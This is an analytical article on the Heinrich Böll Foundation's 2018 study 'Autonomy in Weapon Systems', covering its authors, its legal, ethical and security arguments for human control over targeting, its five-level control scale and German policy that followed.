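# The Heinrich Böll Foundation's 2018 study on autonomy in weapon systems

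## The study, its authors and the German debate it entered

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, by Amoroso, Sauer and colleagues, is a 56-page report on the military use of artificial intelligence. The Heinrich Böll Foundation, a German political foundation close to the Green party, published it in May 2018. It focuses on autonomous weapon systems (AWS), which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. The five authors, all academics, argue that people must keep control over both steps. They ask the German government to publish a national policy on autonomy in weapons, to make human control a legal requirement for every weapon of the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces, and to keep working for an international ban. The subtitle presents military AI as "a Litmus Test for Germany's New Foreign and Security Policy".

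### The foundation and its task force

The foundation is named after the novelist Heinrich Böll. In *The Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung*, it describes itself as affiliated with the Greens but independent of the party and of its group in the Bundestag, the German parliament. Public money funds its work, which includes political education, publishing and support for partners abroad through more than 30 foreign offices.

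The foundation had taken up military robots well before 2018. In 2013, after the failure of Euro Hawk, a Bundeswehr drone project, set off a public argument about drones, the foundation devoted its annual foreign policy conference to the subject. *Challenges to peace and security in times of drones*, which includes a summary of the conference, shows that participants disagreed. The philosopher Daniel Statman saw no reason in principle to reject fully automatic weapons, since better programming would allow more precise strikes with fewer unintended victims. The physicist Jürgen Altmann replied that Statman had forgotten that other states would react with countermeasures and eventually an arms race. Noel Sharkey, who later co-wrote the 2018 study, said that such weapons were still very poor at identifying legitimate targets. He also thought full automation needed no major advance in AI, citing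 MANTIS, a Bundeswehr system that shoots down incoming shells and rockets.

Gregor Enste, then head of the foundation's foreign and security policy department, set up the Task Force on Disruptive Technologies and 21st Century Warfare in 2017. "Disruptive" is a business term for technologies that displace established products and firms. The authors apply it to war because, they argue, commercial companies now drive progress in AI and robotics, and armies turn the results into new weapons. The task force was asked to analyse the disruptive potential of these technologies and suggest commitments that Germany could adopt for itself.

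During 2017 its members held discussions with the Federal Foreign Office, the Ministry of Defence and the defence industry. Two workshops in Berlin brought in outside specialists, including the international lawyer Robin Geiss, a lieutenant colonel from NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre, and Marcel Dickow of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP), a Berlin think tank. Two participants came from Green party groups, one of them in the Bundestag. Altmann commented on an early draft. The five authors are solely responsible for the text.

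Frank Sauer, a political scientist at the Bundeswehr University Munich, led the task force. He works on international security and the role of technology in modern armed forces. Daniele Amoroso is an international lawyer at the University of Cagliari. Sharkey is an emeritus professor of AI and robotics at Sheffield and was among the first scholars to warn the public about autonomous weapons. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Lancaster, studies how people and computers work together, and especially why situational awareness is so hard to automate. She spent more than twenty years at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center. Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher in Naples, coordinated the first European project on the ethics of robotic systems, from 2005 to 2008.

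All five belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which Sharkey co-founded. They came from a wide range of disciplines but differed little in their opinions. No defender of autonomous weapons sat on the task force, and the authors acknowledge that a shared concern about these weapons brought them together.

Enste's successor, Giorgio Franceschini, expresses the campaigning purpose most plainly in the preface. He compares the task force to the foundation's earlier work for a ban on nuclear weapons. In 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, a long-standing partner of the foundation, won the Nobel Peace Prize. Ten years earlier, parts of the security establishment had found the idea of a ban amusing. Franceschini calls the effort against autonomous weapons "another seemingly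 hopeless battle" and hopes that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of non-governmental organisations, will be equally successful.

This argument is weak. No nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban, and Germany stayed away from the negotiations. In their chapter on global security, the authors describe autonomous weapons as easier to obtain than nuclear ones and harder to regulate, because they need no ores or centrifuges and their autonomy is essentially a matter of software. The foundation openly called for a ban and the authors want one too, but their legal, technical, ethical and strategic reasons have to be convincing without the preface's optimism.

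### The litmus test

During the Cold War the Bundeswehr existed to deter an attack. In 1994 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled that parliament could send German forces on missions outside NATO territory, within systems of collective security such as the United Nations and NATO. Missions abroad then multiplied, the largest in Afghanistan. By 2018 leading politicians were promising that Germany would engage earlier and more decisively in world affairs, and Donald Trump's first presidency had further raised expectations of Germany. The public remained wary of new military commitments.

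Amoroso and colleagues draw a two-step argument from this history. They first propose that what they call self-commitments, the limits Germany places on its own armed forces, indicate where its more active foreign policy is heading. Their reasoning, stated here a little more fully than in the study, is that the restrictions a country accepts when it sends more troops show what sort of power it intends to be, while the deployments alone show only that it is doing more.

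New weapons conflict with existing legal and ethical rules, as the controversy over armed drones had shown, and a government then has to decide which of its norms to keep. Autonomous weapons were a good test because Germany had not yet made that decision. Unlike the United States, Britain and the Netherlands, it had no national policy on autonomy in weapons.

The authors take the standard for their litmus test from Article 1 of the Basic Law, the German constitution, under which human dignity is inviolable and all state authority must respect and protect it. They treat dignity as the "Archimedean point" of the whole debate and conclude that a society which accepts it cannot hand the selection and attack of targets to algorithms. But a government could take Article 1 seriously and still deny that it settles how a missile may find a tank, and such a government would not see buying an autonomous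 weapon as a failure of principle. The litmus test will therefore persuade mainly readers who accept the dignity argument. The opening observation, that self-imposed limits reveal something about a country's foreign policy, is plausible either way.

### The coalition pledges of 2013 and 2018

In their 2013 coalition treaty, the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) and the Social Democrats (SPD) had already promised to work to outlaw, under international law, fully automated weapons that take the decision to use force away from people. The promise came out of a dispute about drones. According to Darmstädter Signal (2013), a circle of critical Bundeswehr soldiers, the Christian Democrats had wanted to buy drones for reconnaissance and combat. The parties instead agreed to reject illegal killings with armed drones, call for such drones to come under arms control, and add the pledge on automated weapons.

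The treaty was still a draft when states agreed that same November to open talks on the subject within a UN weapons convention. The defence blog Augen geradeaus! reported the agreement in *Anlauf für Verbot ‚von ‚Killer-Robotern‘ in der UN-Waffenkonvention* (2013).

The same parties renewed the pledge in 2018. In the text that the SPD published, they reject autonomous weapon systems that are beyond human control and want to outlaw them worldwide. The new text replaced "fully automated" with "autonomous" and dropped the reference to international law. The German verb *ächten* can mean political condemnation as well as legal prohibition, so the newer wording leaves more room for an outcome short of a treaty. Amoroso and colleagues cite both documents as pledges to work for an international ban, which is a fair reading of the 2013 text but slightly generous for the 2018 one. Neither pledge limits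 autonomy in the Bundeswehr's own weapons, a gap that several of the report's recommendations aim to fill.

### Law, forum and the idea of human control

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in war. It requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and not to direct attacks against civilians. It also forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage.

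The UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts or bans weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its member states meet in Geneva and decide by consensus. They began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and have done so in a formal Group of Governmental Experts since 2017. A protocol to the convention pre-emptively banned blinding laser weapons, and campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons cite it as a precedent.

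The report's demands are based on "meaningful human control", a phrase whose exact meaning remains in dispute. Roughly, it means that a person must have enough information, time and power to judge an attack and to stop it. Governments had often promised something looser, a "human in the loop". The authors object that this human might only have programmed the mission or pressed the button that activated the weapon, without judging whether a particular target was legitimate. They propose a scale with five levels of control.

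### Two definitions of autonomy

States could not agree on what made a weapon autonomous. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence reserved the word for systems with a situational understanding comparable to that of a competent human. The US Department of Defense sets a much lower threshold, calling a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes IHL, likewise looks at what it calls the critical functions, which are selecting a target (detecting and identifying it) and attacking it (using force against it).

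The American and Red Cross definitions do not depend on how intelligent the machine is. A weapon with a crude sensor and a short list of target signatures qualifies as autonomous if nobody intervenes between activation and strike. Tamburrini calls this "task autonomy".

Amoroso and colleagues recommend the ICRC's definition or one like it. No existing weapon meets the British standard and nobody can reliably predict when one might, so using that definition would postpone the whole problem indefinitely. Yet the worries about unlawful attacks and missing responsibility arise as soon as a weapon strikes without a human decision, whether or not it understands anything. They also suspect that some states could use endless questions about definitions to slow the talks in Geneva, and a short functional definition would give those states less to question. They avoid the diplomats' usual term, *lethal*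 autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), because they think the problems do not depend on lethality.

Some autonomous weapons are already in service. The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, an armed unmanned aircraft that stays over an area until it finds a target. When it detects a radar signal, it checks a database to see whether the radar is friendly and, if not, dives into the source. No operator approves the dive, and Harpy cannot distinguish a radar in an anti-aircraft position from one on the roof of a school.

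Brimstone, a British air-to-ground missile for use against tanks, is harder to classify because it counts as autonomous in only one of its two firing modes. In laser-guided mode, an operator picks out the specific target. In lock-on mode, which is the autonomous one, operators load targeting data in advance, including the boundaries of a search area. The missile then searches that area for armoured enemy vehicles, selects among them and attacks with no further human involvement. Operators choose the mode based on what they know of the situation, such as whether civilians or friendly forces are near the targets.

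British doctrine from 2017 holds that the country's weapons will always be under human control, since a person sets the parameters even in automatic modes. By that reasoning, whoever chose lock-on mode and drew the search area has exercised control, while by the ICRC's, that person has handed over the selection of the target. The two sides agree on the facts but disagree about whether a judgement about an area, made before launch, can replace a judgement about each target. The authors hold that it cannot for targets with people in them.

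The authors use "fully autonomous weapons", their term for what they want to prohibit, in two senses. In one place it means weapons outside meaningful human control, but in their recommendations it covers every weapon with autonomy in the critical functions. Read literally, the recommendation would prohibit defensive systems such as MANTIS, which the authors want the Bundeswehr to keep under strict conditions. They concede that no single standard of human control suits all weapons, and they leave most decisions on particular systems to the implementation stage.

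The German government defined autonomous weapons differently. About six weeks after the report appeared, it answered questions from Green members of parliament, in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Regulierung von Autonomen Waffensystemen* (2018). It said its answers concerned only conceivable future weapons that remove decisions over life and death entirely from human control. It excluded systems with autonomous sub-functions, such as those for clearing mines or protecting troops. By this definition, the Bundeswehr had no autonomous or even partly autonomous weapons, only remote-controlled systems and automated ones that follow pre-programmed algorithms.

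Not all German experts accepted the government's definition. Dahlmann and Dickow (2019), writing for SWP, defined such weapons by the selection and attack of targets without human intervention, although Dickow had been a guest at the task force's workshops and so was not wholly independent. The government's definition allowed Germany to support a worldwide ban without giving up or even examining any of its own weapons, whereas under the study's definition it would first have to say what it meant to do about MANTIS.

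## The case for keeping targeting decisions with people, and the objections

Amoroso and colleagues defend human control over the selection and attack of targets on four grounds: the law of war, personal responsibility, human dignity and international security. A machine that could reliably tell civilians from soldiers would remove most of the legal argument, and a more predictable one would weaken the arguments about responsibility and security. The dignity argument would still apply however well the machine performed, because the objection is to a machine making the decision at all.

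Several of the best-known objections are older than the study. In 2012 Human Rights Watch called for a complete ban on fully autonomous weapons, and lawyers who thought existing law was adequate wrote replies. The 2018 study answers some of these replies directly.

### What a lawful machine would have to recognise

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* argues that nobody can define a civilian precisely enough to program a computer to spare civilians. The Geneva Conventions supply no definition that a programmer could use, and in many wars fighters wear no uniform, so a person's status depends on behaviour. Civilians who take a direct part in the fighting lose their protection while they do so. Cameras, infrared sensors and lidar can register shapes and heat, but judging what a person is doing, and why, takes experience and an understanding of the whole situation.

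Proportionality, the rule against excessive civilian harm, is harder still. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, Schmitt (2013), an international lawyer at the US Naval War College, describes how armed forces already estimate civilian casualties from a weapon's precision, its blast and the likely number of people in nearby buildings. A commander then judges the military advantage, which changes as the war goes on. Destroying a command post is worth more early in a war than when the enemy is close to defeat. Schmitt thought machines unlikely to make that judgement well in the near future, but suggested that people could set a deliberately low limit on civilian harm for each type of target, such as a tank. Operators would adjust the limit as the situation changed, and software could raise it for a concentration of tanks or lower it for a single tank driving away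 from the front.

Amoroso and colleagues object that nobody can fix such a limit once and for all, because an attacker must keep reassessing proportionality until the attack is over. This slightly understates Schmitt's proposal, which included adjustable limits, but the objection still holds. If people adjust the limit in real time, the weapon is hardly autonomous, and if software adjusts it, the software needs the judgement that the preset limit was meant to replace.

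Schmitt also points out that some battlefields contain no civilians. Iraq's Scud missiles in the 1990–91 Gulf War were far too inaccurate to use lawfully against cities, but Iraq could lawfully have fired them at troops in open desert. Similarly, an autonomous weapon that cannot recognise a civilian might lawfully attack tanks in a remote desert or warships far from any shipping lane. The study answers that nobody may attack a person who is surrendering, or who is defenceless through wounds, sickness, shipwreck or unconsciousness. This rule applies wherever there are people, so it would protect a tank crew surrendering in an empty desert.

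That is a good answer where a weapon targets individual soldiers, but it is less convincing for attacks on ships and vehicles. A pilot who fires a missile from a hundred miles away cannot see a white flag either, and Schmitt notes that nobody seriously calls such missiles unlawful in themselves. The legal argument therefore justifies strict limits on where and against whom armies use these weapons, but not a ban on all of them. Crootof (2015), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Proportionality*, likewise thought the real question was how to regulate their use.

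### Why passing a test proves little

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. According to a 2016 count cited in the study, only about twelve states had the means to carry out such reviews. A text reproduced in the ICRC's casebook describes the reviews as internal exercises that rely on good faith, and says nobody can force a state to disclose the results.

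The study's technical objection applies even to an honest review. A trial in which a weapon fires on a surrendering soldier shows that the weapon fails, but a thousand successful trials cover only a thousand situations, and war produces an unlimited number of others. According to the study, there was no known way in 2018 to formally verify an autonomous system, which means proving mathematically that its software does what it should. Better methods would not be enough on their own, because such a proof needs an exact specification, and there is no exact specification of a civilian.

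The authors ask whether anyone can guarantee that a machine will comply with the law, a standard no army has ever met, since no test can prove that a soldier will always obey it. Schmitt notes that the law requires reasonableness from people and machines alike. The authors could have replied that one soldier's bad judgement affects only that soldier's decisions, while a software fault is present in every copy. A fairer test would compare error rates, and Sassòli (2014), in *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, asked for agreed measures for this comparison.

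Anderson and Waxman (2017), two American law professors, argue in *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law* that there is no solid basis for predicting that machines will never be able to comply with the law. They cite the roboticist Ronald Arkin, who proposes to settle the question by trying to build machines that can. They suggest that, until then, armies could impose limits stricter than the law, for instance by programming a weapon to hold fire whenever it detects a civilian. The weapon would still have to recognise civilians, unless it held fire for any person.

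Amoroso and colleagues do not rule out autonomous weapons forever either. They accept that compliant weapons may one day exist and want those who promise them to prove it. The disagreement is about who carries the burden of proof until then. They are right to put it on whoever wants to field the weapons, because mistakes kill people. This justifies keeping an unproven weapon out of service, but it does not show that the weapon should stay banned if the proof arrives.

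### The technical judgements of 2018 and the wars since

In 2018 the authors thought machines would be unable to target lawfully in cluttered surroundings for the foreseeable future, and they knew of no research programme likely to change that. AI has advanced so much since then that this assessment is out of date. The German Institute for Global and Area Studies in Hamburg, GIGA (2026), says more cautiously that AI cannot yet fully replicate the professional judgement of a trained soldier, but that this may soon change. It is much firmer about the autonomous weapons already in use in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan, which in its view cannot reliably tell fighters from civilians in a crowded city.

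The evidence behind this apparent confirmation of the study is thin. GIGA's list of existing systems classes two weapons used in Ukraine, the American Switchblade and the Iranian Shahed-136, as having a human in the loop. The two it classes as operating without one are Harpy, a munition that homes in on radar, and the Sensor-Fuzed Weapon, an American cluster bomb whose submunitions look for the heat of vehicles. GIGA supports its verdict with general reasoning about context and gives no error rates for these weapons or for soldiers in the same conditions. These examples do not establish the 2018 prediction about distinction, though it may well still hold.

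GIGA is more useful on predictability because it distinguishes two ways of using machine learning. With offline learning, engineers train a system before deployment and it then stops learning, so reviewers can examine the system that soldiers will use. With online learning, the system keeps changing in the field, so an earlier review soon loses its value. Amoroso and colleagues had described unpredictability as inherent in autonomous systems. A state could meet part of their objection by prohibiting learning in the field, though a fixed program can still behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar surroundings.

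*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) defends these weapons on legal grounds, arguing that critics misunderstand the rule of distinction, define autonomous weapons too broadly and ignore how armies actually develop and deploy them. The 2018 study is somewhat open to the complaint about definitions, because its definition includes missiles that search for armoured vehicles, while most of its evidence on distinction concerns recognising people.

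### Who answers for a machine's crime

Suppose an autonomous weapon, used as intended, kills a group of soldiers who are surrendering. If a soldier had killed them deliberately, it would be a war crime with an obvious suspect. When the weapon kills them, the possible defendants include the programmer, the manufacturer, the procurement official, the lawyer who reviewed the weapon, the commander and the crew who launched it. All of them contributed and each can blame the others, which the study calls the problem of "many hands". A conviction also requires intent, knowledge or recklessness, and people who could not foresee what the weapon would do can argue that they had none of these.

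The authors reject every remedy that other lawyers have offered:

- Command responsibility makes superiors liable for crimes by subordinates that they knew of, or had reason to know of, and failed to prevent or punish. It presupposes a subordinate whom the commander can train, punish and effectively control. An autonomous weapon may act faster than any commander can intervene.
- Liability for developers and procurement officials runs into unpredictability again, since even the designers may be unable to explain what the system did.
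- "Opaque recklessness" would allow a court to convict people who knew that their conduct was dangerous but not in what way. The authors think this risks making a scapegoat of whoever stood nearest.
- State responsibility and corporate product liability leave no individual to deter or punish. The authors quote the Nuremberg tribunal, which held that men, "not by abstract entities", commit international crimes.

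Schmitt denies that there is an accountability gap, because a person always programs the weapon and decides to use it. An operator who sends a weapon that cannot recognise civilians into a crowded area commits the war crime of indiscriminate attack, and so does the commander who ordered it. Amoroso and colleagues accept that some cases are this clear. The remaining dispute is about weapons that normally work but then fail in a way nobody expected.

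Their first argument weakens their second. If autonomous weapons are as unpredictable as they say, a commander who releases one near civilians knows this, and knowingly taking an unjustified risk with civilian lives is close to recklessness in the ordinary sense. The idea of "opaque recklessness" may therefore be less strained than they allow.

Anderson and Waxman object that criminal trials are only one way of enforcing the law of war. In their view, the law protects people mainly through rules of engagement and through pressure and sanctions on the side that breaks it, and insisting on an individual culprit could block weapons that would reduce the harm of war. The two sides disagree about whether it is enough for the law to reduce suffering or whether someone must also answer for it. More predictable machines would leave fewer unexplained failures, and legislators could make a named officer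 answerable for each activation, but neither would settle that disagreement.

### Dignity, and the hijacked aircraft

The dignity argument has two versions. The first is based on the duties of whoever kills, since taking a life is arbitrary unless a human being has considered the decision and understood what the loss of that life means. The second is based on the rights of the person killed, who must have some chance, however hopeless, of appealing to the enemy's humanity. That chance doesn't exist with a machine, which follows rules fixed in advance or extrapolated from past data.

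The second version would also apply to artillery and long-range missiles, whose victims cannot appeal to anyone either, but few people think these weapons violate dignity for that reason. The first version handles these cases better, because a person decided to fire the shell. It is harder to apply to Brimstone's lock-on mode, which raises the question of whether a decision to attack any tank in an area involves enough human judgement.

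Anderson and Waxman grant that there may be something degrading about being killed by a machine's decision, but they think dignity has to give way at some point if the machine clearly kills fewer people. Amoroso and colleagues answer that no good consequence can justify violating human dignity, and they draw on German constitutional law for support.

In its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a provision that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked aircraft about to be used as a weapon. The court reasoned that shooting down the aircraft to save people on the ground would treat its defenceless passengers and crew as mere objects, even though they would probably die soon anyway. The judgment is a very strong precedent for refusing to trade dignity against lives.

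The study does not mention the Court's other finding, that shooting down an aircraft carrying only the attackers does not violate their dignity. They have chosen to attack, and holding them to the consequences of their own conduct respects them as persons. The Court struck the provision down for that case as well, but only because the federal legislature had no power to enact it. The Court thought it obvious that shooting down unmanned aircraft raises no dignity problem, and the same would apply to the rockets and shells that MANTIS intercepts.

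Enemy combatants do not fit either half of the ruling. They are not bystanders like the passengers, and although they are more like the attackers, the Court was discussing people who attack unlawfully. Soldiers may lawfully fight, and they may be conscripts or asleep in barracks when attacked. The passage on innocent passengers also refers expressly to the use of the armed forces "outside of a state of war". Most importantly, in the aviation case a human, the minister, would have made the decision. The treatment of the passengers violated their dignity, whoever gave the order. The judgment therefore does not show that handing a decision to software is itself a violation.

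Oddly, the finding on attackers gives the authors some support. The Bundesverfassungsgericht gave weight to the fact that hijackers can save themselves at any time by turning away or landing, for instance after a warning shot. Soldiers facing a weapon that cannot recognise surrender have no comparable way to save themselves. This is a sounder basis for the rights-based version of the argument than an appeal to mercy, but it makes that version depend on technology after all, because a machine that did recognise surrender would meet the objection.

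The authors also cite the Martens Clause of 1899, which protects civilians and combatants under "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule applies. As evidence of public conscience they offer government statements, a European Parliament resolution and opinion surveys, including an American one in which members of the armed forces were especially hostile to such weapons. They admit that nobody knows whose conscience counts or how to measure it, and they refer to a critical study of the surveys. The clause adds little to an argument that is unconvincing without it, and Schmitt regards it as a stopgap that has lost most of its importance as treaties have multiplied.

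### Swarms, speed and the flash crash

The security argument is that these weapons could spread easily because people can copy or steal the software that makes them autonomous. The study says it was already possible by 2018 to convert a remotely controlled combat drone to fire in response to a simple pattern-recognition program. The conversion is easier for governments and armed groups that care less about the law. GIGA describes how Iran built up its drone programme with civilian technology despite decades of sanctions, which supports the study's warning about commercial parts. Because the software is easy to copy, any ban would also be difficult to verify, and the study concedes that arms control here cannot work by counting weapons.

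The study's greater concern is swarms, large groups of cheap drones that coordinate through simple local rules without a central controller. A swarm can attack from many directions at once, and a person can at best supervise it as a whole. If two hostile swarms operated close together, each would have a split second to react. One side's software might mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and fire, and the other side's would respond before anyone had checked.

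Amoroso and colleagues compare such runaway interaction to the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when many prices in New York fell by nearly 6 per cent within minutes. High-speed trading programs played an essential part in the crash. Automatic "circuit breakers" then suspended high-speed trading and prices soon recovered, but no authority above states can suspend a battle. During the Cold War, human delay provided some of that protection. Early-warning systems gave false alarms of nuclear attack, caused by sunlight on clouds or a training tape loaded by mistake, and officers had time to doubt them, though sometimes as little as ten minutes.

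The analogy with automated trading explains how an accident could happen, but not how likely it is. Trading programs interact all day, whereas hostile swarms would rarely meet. Designers could also build in pauses, at the risk of losing to a faster opponent. The study limits the danger to conflicts in which both sides have such weapons. People are not always a reliable safeguard either. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending to attack. The ship's computers had correctly shown it climbing, as Schmitt points out.

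### Could machines spare civilians?

The humanitarian case for autonomous weapons starts from such failures. Arkin argues that machines free of fear, anger and the need to protect themselves might spare civilians whom soldiers would kill. Sassòli, who had seen many violations by people in real wars, writes that a robot cannot hate or tire and can hold its fire until the last moment, once it has established that the target is legitimate. His conditions are that the machine must be able to perceive what the law makes relevant, that it must have constantly updated information on military advantage, and that the law must clarify who is responsible for its design. The debate continues in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), where the lawyer Kevin Jon Heller defends his comparison of humans and machines against critics who find him too optimistic about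 technology.

Amoroso and colleagues dismiss talk of emotions as anthropomorphic. They say a machine that can't feel anger can't feel compassion either, so both are best left aside. This answers the argument about hatred but not the one about self-preservation. A soldier who is unsure may shoot first to stay alive, whereas a machine can hold its fire because an army can accept losing it. That advantage doesn't depend on feelings. A better reply is that a remotely controlled drone has the same advantage and still leaves the decision to a person, as long as its radio link isn't jammed.

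The study's main objection to the humanitarian case for autonomous weapons is that it counts only effects on the battlefield. Even if the weapons saved lives in particular engagements, arms races, easier resort to force and accidental escalation could cause many more deaths. The study concludes that these risks outweigh the benefits "by far", but it estimates neither. Sauer's *Stepping back from the brink* (2021) similarly concludes that the strategic and ethical risks outweigh the military benefits. This judgement is plausible for swarms facing each other at machine speed, but much harder to defend for a single missile searching empty desert for tanks.

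## Five levels of human control and the rules proposed for the German armed forces

In 2015 German diplomats told the arms-control talks in Geneva that Germany would not cross the "red line" to weapons that decide over life and death without any possibility of human intervention. But an operator with five seconds to cancel an attack and an officer with an hour to study the target can both intervene. Amoroso and colleagues wanted a standard that would distinguish these cases, and found one in research on how people supervise machines.

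### Who picks the target and who can stop the attack

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described ten levels of control over remotely operated undersea machines, ranging from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. Sharkey later cut these to five and applied them to weapons. The task force presented his version as a starting point for discussion.

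| Level | Division of work | The authors' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person considers the target before starting each attack | The ideal, to follow whenever possible |
| 2 | Software lists targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable if the person has the time and knowledge to reject any of them |
| 3 | Software picks a target and a person must approve the attack | Risky, because people tend to trust the computer, but still permitted |
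| 4 | Software picks a target and attacks unless a person vetoes it in a short time | Unacceptable |
| 5 | Software picks a target and attacks with nobody involved | Unacceptable, except for some defences against munitions |

At level 1, the commander must know the situation in the target area at the time of the attack and notice anything that has changed since the planning. There must be time to judge what the target is, whether attacking it is necessary and proportionate, and what else the attack will damage. There must also be a quick way to call off the attack. The study's main concern about level 2 is ranked lists of targets, since a hurried operator will tend to choose whatever is at the top.

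At levels 3 and 4, the software proposes a single target. If the operator does nothing, the weapon holds its fire at level 3 but attacks at level 4. The study rejects level 4 because it requires no person to identify the target. Attacking by default also undermines the presumptions in the law of war that protect civilians.

The scale leaves out where the weapon is, what it is aimed at and how long it operates alone. The Brimstone missile in lock-on mode would be at level 5 whether it was over an empty desert or a village. German policy later depended on the three factors the scale omits.

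### Automation bias

People who work with a computer tend to accept its answer and stop looking for evidence against it. This tendency, called automation bias, is the main objection to level 3. Amoroso and colleagues rely on an experiment that the engineer M. L. Cummings published in 2004, in which operators controlled simulated Tomahawk cruise missiles. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, operators who only had to approve it were significantly less accurate than operators who chose from a list.

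The Heinrich Böll Foundation's study gives no error rates or number of participants, so readers can't tell how large the effect was. The finding also covers only cases in which the computer was wrong. If the software were usually right, operators at level 3 might still make fewer mistakes overall. But the approval step is meant to catch the computer's errors, and it worked badly in those cases.

The study's other evidence comes from Patriot, an American air defence system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and at least one American F/A-18 (the study counts two), killing the crews. The study presents the shootdowns as a warning about level 4, where the operator has only a short time to object. It also cites decades of experience with Patriot as confirmation of automation bias at level 3. The incidents show that trained crews with a chance to intervene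 can let a mistaken attack go ahead, but not how much safer the same system would be if it required their approval.

### Why MANTIS may shoot down a shell but not fire back

The ban on level 5 has one exception, for defences against incoming munitions, such as the Bundeswehr's MANTIS. The study calls these SARMO ("Sense and React to Military Objects") systems. A mortar shell arrives too quickly for anyone to veto each shot, and destroying it in the air does not mean attacking a person.

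A SARMO system may repeat only a small set of pre-programmed actions, from a fixed base or a ship mount, in uncluttered surroundings with very little risk to civilians. It must be predictable and unable to adopt a new targeting goal once activated. It may defend only against direct attacks by uncrewed objects, when time is short. People must watch it constantly and be able to shut it down quickly. Its design must also make it nearly impossible for anyone in the field to use it against other targets.

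MANTIS reportedly works at level 3 most of the time, with a person approving every interception. The study still places it at level 5 because it can work without approval. The study does not count the off switch as a veto, because an operator who uses it stops the whole system after noticing a problem, without having judged each shot.

MANTIS also shows how such an exception could grow. The system uses the speed and path of an incoming shell to work out where to fire. A future version could use the same data to calculate where the shell came from, and another weapon could then strike that spot almost instantly. The study would forbid this because the data show where the mortar was, but not who is there now. An attacker could have set it up in a residential area and fired it by remote control. The study would allow the system to pass the location to a commander, who would decide whether there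 is a lawful target there, whether attacking it is necessary and what response would be proportionate.

The distinction is sensible and easy to apply to MANTIS, but harder to apply to Patriot, which the Bundeswehr also uses. Patriot can shoot down crewed aircraft, as it did in 2003, so it cannot meet the design condition. Under the proposed rules, a person would have to approve every Patriot launch, even against fast missiles, unless engineers could reliably separate its anti-aircraft and anti-missile functions. The recommendations do not address this problem.

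### The five national recommendations

The authors wanted Germany to act at home because the talks in Geneva were slow, and because they thought national policies could still shape a young international debate. They added a call for an international ban to five demands about Germany's own forces:

1. Draw up a national policy on autonomy in weapons and publish it.
2. Adopt a simple definition like the Red Cross's.
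3. Make meaningful human control a legal requirement for all Bundeswehr weapons and allow no autonomy in target selection beyond level 3.
4. Keep investigating how much control people have over future weapons, and train soldiers accordingly.
5. Regulate SARMO systems so that they meet the conditions on design and use.

The third demand conflicts with the paragraph that introduces the list. In that paragraph, Amoroso and colleagues write that, for the Bundeswehr, meaningful human control means that a person deliberates about a target before starting any individual attack, which is level 1. The list then permits levels 2 and 3, although they explained a few pages earlier that level 3 encourages people to stop thinking.

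The two passages can be reconciled. The definition of level 3 does not limit the time for approval, so an operator with good information could deliberate as carefully as at level 1 before approving an attack. The authors probably meant level 1 to describe the quality of judgement they want and level 3 to be the legal minimum, with the research and training in the fourth demand intended to bring practice at level 3 up to that quality. But a law that only prohibited levels 4 and 5 would also allow an operator to approve fifty targets in ten minutes. To achieve what the authors wanted, the law would have to specify the time and information an operator needs, which they leave to later research.

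A smaller inconsistency concerns weapons that attack machines. An interceptor drone that attacks other drones without human approval does not operate from a fixed base, so it fails the conditions for SARMO systems. The introductory paragraph would allow it, because the ban proposed there covers only weapons aimed at people or at targets with people in them, but the third demand would prohibit it.

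### Years without a policy

The Berlin researchers Dahlmann and Dickow argued in 2019 that Germany needed to act on several levels, and they pointed out that air defence already used autonomous weapons. In *Autonome Waffensysteme und menschliche Kontrolle* (SWP, 2021), Dahlmann, Hoffberger-Pippan and Wachs found agreement on the idea of human control but no clarity about how to put it into practice. They wrote that Germany could do more about this both at home and abroad. They also explained that a ban cannot work as it does for cluster munitions, because autonomous functions can appear in very different weapons, or in a network of sensors and launchers, so there is no single type of weapon to prohibit. To address this problem, they suggested using the Red Cross definition, as the 2018 study had done.

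The government kept its statements general. In 2020 it told members of parliament from the Left party that a human must decide on, control and be responsible for the use of a weapon, including the limits and conditions of that use.

Sauer, who had led the task force, was still asking for a policy several years after the study. In *Drei Thesen zur nationalen Regulierung von Autonomie in Waffensystemen*, which appears to date from 2022, he complained that Germany had no up-to-date, binding and official strategy. The United States and France had such documents, and he thought their absence in Germany hurt cooperation with allies on future weapons. He had also given up waiting for the Geneva talks, and wanted Germany to regulate itself first and then argue with more credibility for an international agreement.

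The study proposed two rules for the Bundeswehr. The first is to keep effective human control over its weapons. The second is to do without any system that cannot guarantee this control, and any system aimed exclusively at people, for example one that looks for faces, body heat or a human gait. Human control, which the study distinguishes from remote control, requires that a person can foresee what the weapon will do and manage it at any time, and that its effects can be traced back to that person.

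How much a person has to do depends on the situation. A frigate on the high seas may defend itself automatically against hypersonic missiles and still be under human control. When infantry use a loitering munition in a town, people must select and attack the targets themselves. Sauer left it to the armed forces to write procedures for each kind of unit.

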